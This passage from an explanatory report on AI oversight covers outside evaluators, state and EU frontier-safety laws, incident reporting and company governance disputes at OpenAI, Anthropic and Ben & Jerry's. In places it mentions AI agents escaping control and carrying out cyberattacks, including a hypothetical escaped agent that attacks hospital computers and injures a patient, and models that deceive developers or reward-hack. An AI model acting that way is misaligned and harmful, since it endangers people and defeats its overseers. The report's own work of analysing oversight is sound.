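Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether the team kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception or "reward hacking", which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. OpenAI expects several assessors to divide the work according to their expertise. To test its safeguards, it proposes "grey box" access, which gives testers some inside knowledge but less than full access. Testers would try to get past the safeguards and see whether the model then gives real help with hacking or biological weapons.

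Under the principles, the company and the assessor should agree on scope and access before testing starts. Assessors disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their own findings. The company gets time to fix problems before publication and may ask for redactions.

Delaying publication makes sense for a technical flaw, and security researchers routinely do it, because publishing the flaw before it is patched helps attackers. A delay makes less sense when the finding is that managers ignored a company rule, because there is nothing to patch and the delay mainly gives the company time to prepare its answer.

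The focus on claims gives assessors something definite to test, which a general promise to "take safety seriously" does not. Its drawback is that the company writes the claims, so an assessor could spend months on them without reaching a danger the company never thought to mention. Amodei's version is vaguer but, as stated, broader. He wants evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it says, and an evaluator with a badge and a laptop may find problems that nobody had thought to check for.

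### Security, trade secrets and the shortage of evaluators

Every extra person with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another way they could get it. In two security incidents this year, attackers stole a key from METR that let them use public models, and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a small organisation that knows the secrets of several AI companies is an obvious target.

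Embedding evaluators helps keep confidential material inside the company. An evaluator who works in the company's office on a company laptop has less need to take copies away, and the security team can monitor that laptop as it does everyone else's. An evaluator could still be dishonest, but companies already run the same risk with their own employees.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Reuters reported in October that the companies fear evaluators will carry what they learn to a rival. The two sides have discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at once. But staff may be less frank if a colleague is observing, and limiting evaluators to one company at a time would quickly use up the small supply of them.

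How a company trains its model is among its most valuable secrets and is also what an evaluator most needs to see. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* found that OpenAI had not disclosed the main sources of new human-written training data for its model or the instructions for writing it. An embedded evaluator could read those instructions, check whether they encourage deception, and publish the finding without revealing the instructions themselves.

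METR has already worked roughly like this. Its review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew partly on evidence from an earlier review, for which it had seen five passages missing from the public version of the report then under review, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, so readers can see how much they are taking on trust. METR (2026) also expected Anthropic to revise the public report broadly as its review described. The method works as long as the company cannot remove a conclusion along with the evidence for it, though what the signed agreements allow is a separate matter.

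The shortage of people may be the most serious practical problem. The evaluators are a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who thinks the main difficulty is who will pay them. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. It takes no payment for assessing risks, though it acknowledges in *Featured Research* that companies give it access and let it use their models for free. Anthropic has looked beyond the nonprofits and named as its first embedded evaluator Faculty, which is owned by Anthropic's business partner Accenture.

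A small team of outside evaluators can show that a particular safety claim is false, and the two exercises on monitoring systems needed only one or two people for three weeks. But a team that small can't certify a company as safe. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. A damning report from a small team therefore deserves much more weight than a clean one.

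### The comparison with bank examiners

Krell also noted that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Anthropic invited the comparison, since Amodei's essay cites banking as a precedent for supervisors who work alongside employees.

Resident examiners are government officials who work inside a large bank all year. They have access to its internal systems and staff, look for weaknesses in how it manages risk, and tell management what to fix. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, says they can also limit a bank's growth, force changes in its management, order it to stop an activity and, in extreme cases, close it.

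Amodei's liking for the model is understandable. A bank's risks, like those of an AI system in training, change too quickly for an annual inspection to track and are too complicated to judge from published accounts. An examiner who is on site every day sees how people work when they haven't prepared for a visit.

But an examiner's access and powers come from statute, while an evaluator's come from a contract that the company can decline to renew. Hill told CNBC that she did not know what the evaluators would be doing without enforcement powers. She said that if the company picks them, limits what they see and can ignore their conclusions, they look much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up on its own.

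Bank regulators and embedded evaluators also use publicity in opposite ways. Regulators keep most examination findings secret, partly because bad news can start a run on a bank, and they can do so because they can order changes directly. An embedded evaluator can't order anything, so it has to rely almost entirely on publication to bring about change. Editorial control therefore matters much more for embedded evaluators than for bank regulators.

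Ziegler replies to Hill that evaluators have no veto, but that they can force the company to make an informed decision before release by recording a risk that developers missed. A record that reaches the directors can also count as a red flag under their duty of oversight.

Hill accepts that supervisors with statutory power have also failed to prevent major collapses, and that critics often accuse them of growing too close to the banks. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it. They had seen many of the problems but had not pushed hard enough to get them fixed. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess, and may want jobs there one day, will also be tempted to go easy on them. Hill adds that constant supervision is expensive and can favour large companies over small competitors, which is similar to the FTC chair's complaint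 about moats.

Amodei wants contracts with outside evaluators to come before legislation, not replace it. In September he argued that laws take time and that companies should start without them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. He also includes them among five elements he wants in AI legislation.

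## The case for duties set by law

People who prioritize legislation over contracts with evaluators doubt that voluntary arrangements will last until legislators act. A company can withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short, and it can let an evaluator's contract lapse. A legal duty stays in force until a legislature or a court removes it.

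The law could also help companies that want to be careful. Suppose two companies plan to launch a model in June, and each needs six more weeks to test its model properly. Both would accept the delay if the other did too, but a company that waits alone gives its rival six weeks to win customers. If the law requires the tests, neither loses customers to the other by waiting. A statute also avoids most of the antitrust risk that the White House Accord raises, since companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

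Legal duties can also make it easier to get evidence from companies. An evaluator under contract who can't get a document can complain in public or leave, while an attorney general can sue and ask a court to order the company to hand it over. Reuters reported in November that AI companies had often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

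California's legislature made a similar argument in 2025. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces its finding that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. When Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed his state's law in July 2026, he accused many in Washington of being "captive to special interests" that profit from having no regulation, according to the Daily Herald.

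### What the laws require

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. It addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

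A large developer has to do four main things:

- publish a safety framework and comply with it
- publish a report on each new model, with summaries of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models
- report serious incidents

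It must also avoid materially false statements about any of this, though a reasonable mistake made in good faith is not a violation.

The framework has to explain who inside the company ensures that its processes are followed, how the company reviews risks before a release, and how it uses outsiders to assess them. But the company still chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and can weaken them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore makes a company's policy binding without setting a minimum standard for it. A company could still drop a pledge to pause, but it would have to disclose the change if the pledge was in its framework.

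New York and Illinois followed the same template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). This partly answers the complaint that safety rules go out of date, because the office can change a rule without a new statute.

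Illinois goes furthest of the three by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from making companies document their risk management to making them show that it works.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in 2025 turns these duties into detailed steps. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model, to assign responsibility for risk at every level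 up to the board, and in most cases to bring in independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show that it meets the act's requirements in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined.

| | California | Illinois | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
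| What they publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | The same, plus a redacted audit report and a summary | Broadly as in California | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed (code) |
| When they report incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (code) |
| Who audits | Nobody has to | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | Nobody has to | Independent evaluators, with exceptions (code); the European Commission can also evaluate models |
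| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff and an anonymous internal channel | Similar, with weaker remedies | Nothing specific in the act; general employment law applies | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

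The American penalties are small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. A company with $50 billion in revenue could owe up to $1.5 billion under the European formula. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that none of the three state laws gives a regulator. In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties.

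State law may affect directors more than the fines suggest, because it creates the kind of specific legal duty that was missing in the SolarWinds case. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, which is about AI systems that rewrite themselves, argues that SB 53 also gives the boards of covered companies a statutory obligation to oversee. No court has yet applied the duty of oversight to such systems. But if a board knowingly lets its company ignore a framework that the law requires it to follow, the directors will find it harder to call this an ordinary business risk.

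### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. They can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or a colleague with authority to investigate. If the company punishes an employee and the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Courts can award the employee's legal fees.

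SB 53 gives strong whistleblower protection to a fairly small group. An engineer with no safety role has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not cover a safety researcher who takes a concern to a journalist or an outside evaluator.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and update the person who made each report every month. At least once a quarter, the company has to share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. Anything the directors learn this way may count as a red flag.

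Illinois copies the channel and the ban on retaliation but leaves out the rules on the burden of proof and legal fees.

### Auditors and their licences

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors a right of access that a contract would not have to include. The company must show them everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. It may require them to read on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies.

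The auditor must sign a report stating whether the company has substantially complied and describing any material deviations. The auditor must also assess internal controls, including whether the company has given the senior people responsible enough power to do their jobs. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, so it may not legally remove a finding simply because it looks bad. It must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. However, the state normally receives the redacted version too, so excessive redactions will be harder to spot.

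The audit covers compliance, which is narrower than safety. If a company writes a feeble framework and follows it faithfully, it can pass.

Illinois requires auditors to be competent but has no licensing system. California has the opposite arrangement, with new rules for auditors and no duty to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on this in September 2026:

- **SB 813** tells a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. They may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to use one. If someone later sues over harm from a model, a court may consider a completed audit as evidence, but the audit does not settle the case.
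- **AB 1405** creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on nobody may sell an audit of the kind it covers without registering. The agency can investigate misconduct and strike an auditor off, and auditing firms may not punish their own whistleblowers.

The legislature softened AB 1405. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, according to the versions collected in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

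### An example: who hears about a serious incident

In another version of the earlier escaped-agent example, set in March 2027, a large developer sells a model in the United States and Europe and has signed the European code. On Monday 1 March, its engineers discover that an agent running on the model has escaped an internal test and broken into the computers of a hospital group in Chicago and Dublin. Wards switch to paper records. On Wednesday, the hospitals tell the company that the attack has caused a machine to fail, that a patient has been seriously injured, and that other patients are in danger.

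| Deadline | Who hears | What the company must tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 March | The police or another suitable public safety agency | That there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (24 hours) |
| Saturday 6 March | The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Illinois attorney general | The date, why the incident qualifies, and a short, plain description (72 hours) |
| Saturday 6 March | The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Much the same, including whether the incident involved internal use of the model (72 hours) |
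| Saturday 6 March | The EU's AI Office | An initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, with updates to follow (5 days from Monday) |
| Thursday 18 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | Much the same as in New York (15 days) |

In the American states, the reporting period starts on Wednesday, because the laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Without an injury, the attack would count only if it caused catastrophic harm, or if the model had deceived its developer to get around safety controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Two days with the hospitals' computers down do not count by themselves. Under this definition, even the 24-hour warning will usually come after somebody has been hurt.

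An attack on a software company could therefore fall outside the reporting rules. This may be one reason California's lawsuit against OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks relies, according to Reuters, on consumer protection and public nuisance law.

California's reporting deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, so a company that is slow to notice what its agents have done, as OpenAI was with Hugging Face, also gets more time to report it. Illinois is a little stricter, and its deadline runs from when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

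The public might not learn of an incident for a long time. California and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws, although officials may pass them to other parts of government. California's emergency office publishes an annual summary without the companies' names. The frontier safety laws don't require the developer to tell its board of directors either, but a report through the whistleblower channel would reach the board within a quarter.

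### What Congress is considering

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that requires safety audits of frontier models or overrides the state laws. The main attempt comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

A bipartisan draft bill called the Great American AI Act was released in June. It would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the override of state laws, and warned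 that technology companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, for developers of models above 10²⁶ operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn this limit into a "floor", so that more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Illinois's annual audit requirement could survive under a floor but might not under a broad ban.

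Any bill that has not passed by early January will lapse with the current Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. The Trump administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In February it told Utah's Senate leader that a Republican frontier safety bill in the state was "unfixable", and the bill died. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models, but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain under divided government.

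### Conflicting rules

Companies complain that each new state law adds another set of definitions and deadlines. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, wants one standard for all 50 states. At a debate on 1 December, he argued that conflicting rules are especially expensive for small businesses and could drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that total is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

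This argument is weaker against the frontier safety laws than against state AI laws in general. Small businesses almost never train models of the size covered, and most of the duties start at $500 million in revenue. One of the conflicts Schruers described was about checking internet users' ages, which is a different subject. New York also amended its act to bring it closer to California's, adding the same kind of revenue test for large developers (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The incident deadlines still differ, but a company that reports to everyone within 72 hours meets all three deadlines.

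California and Illinois have also prepared for a federal law. California can accept compliance with federal incident reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own, and Illinois can do the same if the federal rules also require equivalent audits.

The complaint will be stronger if many more states adopt their own variations. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, plans to reintroduce it next year. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he objects to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposes that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. That would give companies most of the consistency they want, though at the strictest level.

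### Auditors who depend on their clients

In Illinois, the auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. But the company chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. The California Chamber of Commerce raised another problem when it opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. According to a hearing summary from Citizen Portal, its witness called a register "premature" because AI auditing has no objective standards, and warned that it could encourage audits of doubtful quality.

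Supporters can reply that listed companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts. That system failed at the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts before the company's collapse in 2001. Congress still let companies pay their auditors, but it created a public board to inspect audit firms and made independent directors responsible for hiring them. California's register is a small step towards an inspection board. Illinois could copy the hiring rule, since its law does not specify who inside the company picks the auditor.

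Even an auditor that depends on the company is in a somewhat better position under the Illinois law than under a voluntary contract. The company can replace a difficult auditor, but it must still publish the new auditor's findings. The lack of standards is a harder objection to answer. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet agreed what those are for frontier AI, and the first audits are due in 2028.

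### Competition with China

Opponents of regulation also fear that it would slow American companies but not their Chinese rivals. The most capable models have military uses, particularly in hacking, so falling behind could itself be dangerous. On this view, a rule that makes American AI slightly safer could still leave the world less safe if it allows a government that cares less about the risks to take the lead.

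How much this matters depends on what a law makes companies do. The three state laws require documents, reports and, in Illinois, one audit a year, all of which should cost very little compared with training a frontier model. None of them requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before training or releasing a model. Foreign developers that deploy large enough models in these states have the same duties, although a state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. China has also required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023, though largely to control what they say about politics.

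One of the duties in SB 53 may even help the United States keep its lead. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, and stealing a finished model is much cheaper than training one. The objection is stronger against the European Commission's power to restrict a model, and would be stronger still against an American licensing system that delayed releases for months.

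## The case that investors decide in the end

State laws can make a company follow its own safety framework, but people inside the company still decide how strict that framework is. A strict one can cost a lot of money. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave people who do not answer to investors a say in such decisions. Some legal scholars expect financial pressure to prevail anyway, though they disagree about what should be done about it.

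*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, concludes that society should not rely on unusual company structures to keep AI safe. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, accept that directors with a safety mission may give in to commercial pressure, but focus on what happens when they refuse. They argue that directors whom investors can't remove may harm both the investors and the mission, which is a reason to give investors an off switch.

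### Why a protected board may still give in

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies gradually drop their social commitments. A bidder might offer a high price for a clean company, planning to make it more profitable by polluting. A small shareholder who dislikes pollution may still sell, because her few shares won't change the outcome. Directors who want to keep their jobs therefore adopt the polluting policy before a bidder turns up. The usual remedy is to protect directors from shareholders.

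*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this remedy doesn't work at an AI company:

1. The company needs scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing power.
2. A young company has little cash, so it pays for both partly with shares. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reportedly took the form of cloud computing credits.
3. Employees and suppliers who own shares want profits as much as any investor does. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders".
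4. They can also cripple the company by leaving, which an ordinary investor can't do.
5. OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of shareholders but left employees and suppliers free to use theirs.
6. A board that threatens these people's profits must therefore back down or risk losing the company.

The chapter considers two ways to change the incentives. A company could give employees more shares if it meets safety goals, but somebody would have to measure safety, and a board that had already drifted from the mission could set an easy test. Some harms might also appear long after employees had received their shares. Alternatively, the company could issue bonds that cost it more if it abandons its mission, and use the money to pay employees in cash, but it would be difficult to find enough investors to buy them.

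The second step of the argument has become partly outdated since 2025. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to Mowshowitz, so it can afford to pay its staff in cash. But he estimates that it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, so it still depends heavily on its suppliers. Going public also exposes Anthropic to the stock market pressures that Hart and Zingales described, although the founders' votes make a hostile takeover very unlikely.

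### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members: Sam Altman, its chair Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. On Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with every other director except Brockman and learned that he had been fired. Brockman resigned in protest. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

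The directors' reasons are still not entirely clear. Fried and Reiter cite press reports that the directors thought Altman was selling products too hastily and withholding information from them. The board had learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

Microsoft owned 49% of OpenAI's for-profit arm and had committed up to $13 billion to it, but heard about Altman's dismissal only minutes in advance. Although Microsoft said publicly that it remained committed to OpenAI, it privately pressed the board to bring Altman back, as did Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, and other investors. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent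 with the board's mission".

On 19 November the board stood by its decision to remove Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft responded by offering jobs to Altman and Brockman and assuring OpenAI's other employees that it would hire them too, so resigning now carried little risk for them. The next day almost all of them signed the letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned and the board resigned.

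The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had given them few chances to sell their shares, and after Altman's dismissal outside investors began to pull out of deals to buy the shares and considered valuing them at zero. In February 2024, with Altman back, employees could sell shares to Thrive at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

When the board gave way and took Altman back on 22 November, every director except D'Angelo agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

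These events fit the theory of superstakeholders well, but they don't prove that the staff acted for money. Sutskever had taken part in the dismissal, yet he signed the letter and said he regretted his role. Murati signed it too. Fried and Reiter count both among the company's more safety-minded researchers. Other employees may have been loyal to Altman, or unconvinced by the board's brief explanation. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls its own account speculative. The motive matters for the remedy, because paying people in cash would not stop them from leaving out of loyalty.

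Toner and McCauley came to much the same conclusion as the chapter. According to Time, they wrote in May 2024 that self-regulation would be unenforceable under the pressure of such large profits, and that governments had to play an active part. Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's safety leaders, resigned the same month, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic.

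### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's is a Vermont ice cream maker known for supporting progressive causes. Unilever, a large consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 and agreed to an unusual division of power to close the deal.

Ben & Jerry's kept an 11-seat board, and Unilever filled two of the seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could request the removal of one of them. The board was responsible for the company's social mission, its charitable giving and the "essential integrity" of the brand, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought would damage the brand. Unilever controlled finance, operations and the choice of chief executive.

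The two sides kept their disagreements private for about 20 years, though the directors sometimes considered suing. Van den Hoek (2025) describes the partnership as "fraught with challenges and controversies".

In July 2021, the board decided to end sales in the occupied Palestinian territories. The local licensee, Avi Zinger, apparently could not stop selling there while he still sold in Israel, because Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location. Ben & Jerry's therefore announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, had a line added saying the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board publicly disowned the statement.

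At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022, Unilever settled with him by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board's attempt to end these sales had helped make them permanent. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because it hurt both the investors and the directors' own cause.

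The board sued Unilever in 2022 and again in 2024. Unilever then moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit, which disqualified the board's chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By January 2026 only the owner's two appointees were left. The former directors have asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

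The harm to investors is less certain than this account suggests. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a short period, but it published disappointing results around the same time, and one of the news reports that Fried and Reiter cite linked the fall to rising commodity prices. The directors also won some concessions. To settle their first lawsuit, Unilever promised $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups, and it later promised $2 million a year to support Palestinian almond farmers. In a second lawsuit, the board accused Unilever of breaking those promises. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes the paper covers.

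### The argument for an off switch

Fried and Reiter use the two crises to support a general argument:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors who want profits, then let other people decide how much profit to give up.
2. These "self-appointed mission guardians" pursue a goal such as benefiting humanity, which is too open-ended for anyone to reward them for doing it well.
3. Unless investors have an off switch, they can't replace guardians who do it badly.
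4. Guardians may therefore do too little and let profit win, or do too much and harm both the investors and the mission.
5. Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI are the only companies that have combined such guardians with investors who had no off switch, and both had a public crisis.
6. If a large majority of investors could dismiss the guardians, the guardians would be less likely to act recklessly.

Fried and Reiter admit that an off switch also makes guardians less able to protect the public, and they do not claim to know whether society would be better off if OpenAI had one. But they expect investors not to use the switch when humanity really is in danger, if only for fear of public criticism or government intervention.

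This assumes that people will agree on when the danger is real. Evidence that an AI model is dangerous is usually open to dispute until somebody gets hurt, and investors who stand to lose billions from a delay have a strong motive to find the guardians unreasonable. Investors would be most tempted to override the guardians when independent guardians are most useful.

OpenAI's investors still have nothing comparable, even after the company's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general. Holders of two-thirds of the shares the Foundation doesn't own can remove up to a third of the directors in a year, but the Foundation can replace those directors immediately. Fried and Reiter nevertheless doubt that OpenAI's current directors will provoke another crisis soon, because rivals have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would achieve less, and its engineers could take a cancelled project elsewhere.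 Fried and Reiter expect the risk to grow over the years as new directors arrive and circumstances change.

### Who can override Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's stockholders have had the power to override the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust since the company created the Trust in 2023. Lawyers who advised on the design called this power "a kind of failsafe". Using it requires a supermajority, and the required size grows over time. Stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough can also sue to enforce the Trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that they might sue trustees who harm the company, but would be unlikely to sue trustees who allow an unsafe strategy that makes money.

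In 2024, Anthropic's general counsel told Time that Amazon and Google could not use the override because neither held voting shares. When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, Anthropic had not revealed how large the supermajority had to be. The trust agreement was also secret, as was an agreement with investors that could require certain board decisions to have the support of either 61% of the directors or a particular director chosen by investors. The Trust's majority of four directors out of seven is 57%, so it could not make those decisions alone, and outsiders did not know which decisions they were.

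Sources disagree even about which directors the Trust chose. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, among the Trust's four choices as of April 2026, and Chris Liddell among those stockholders chose. This conflicts with the list inferred from Anthropic's announcements. If Fried and Reiter are right, the Trust used one of its four seats for a co-founder who helps run the company.

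The October prospectus made it clearer who could use the override. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the prospectus sets out five classes of stock, only one of which is for sale. Employees other than the founders get their own class, with no economic rights and a vote on limited matters, according to NDTV Profit. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees join them.

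Outside investors seem to have much less power. On general matters, the founders' special share carries more votes than all the publicly traded shares combined. If votes on changes to the Trust are counted the same way, outside investors can't reach even a simple majority without the founders, so they would fall short whatever the exact threshold is.

The override therefore protects investors from reckless trustees only if the founders want it to. It also weakens the Trust as a check on the founders, because they and the people who work for them can change its rules. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* shows that each of the seven founders holds more than 240 million ordinary shares, including some options. Each stake is worth about $20 billion at the offer price, which makes the founders superstakeholders. But they chose to create the Trust, and if they are willing to give up some profit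 for safety, they can stop impatient investors from abolishing it.

### Whether two crises are enough

Two crises are too few to show how often guardians fail. Fried and Reiter found only three companies where guardians had a mission sharply opposed to investors' interests. They leave out the chocolate maker Hershey and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk because the charitable bodies that control them depend on their profits. Excluding them is reasonable, but it leaves very little evidence. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted about 20 years before it broke down in public. Anthropic has avoided a public crisis since 2023, and Fried and Reiter say they don't know whether the off switch is the reason.

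Both failures also involved avoidable mistakes. The Ben & Jerry's contract gave one side control of the brand and the other control of the business, but a licence to sell ice cream involves both. The company's articles called its social mission "nonpartisan", and Fried and Reiter think the board exceeded it. A quick, binding way to settle that question could have prevented the announcement. OpenAI's directors surprised their largest investor, explained themselves poorly and chose an interim chief executive who soon sided with Altman. Better preparation might have kept more staff on their side.

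OpenAI also had a problem that better drafting would not have solved. Its staff could resign, and it depended on Microsoft's computers. Altman once told an interviewer that losing access to those computers would effectively paralyse the company's work. This supports the pessimism of *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. It also weakens the case for an off switch, since OpenAI's investors got their way in five days without any legal power to overrule the board. Fried and Reiter could fairly reply that the investors nearly lost everything first.

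But dismissing a popular chief executive is about the most provocative thing a board can do. Few employees would resign because a board delayed a model by a month, and neither crisis involved a decision like that. Guardians may do better in smaller disputes. In 2008, the chief executive Unilever had chosen for Ben & Jerry's wanted to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The independent board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and by the board's account, Unilever agreed to keep the factory open.

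## Whether a safety committee can stop a model

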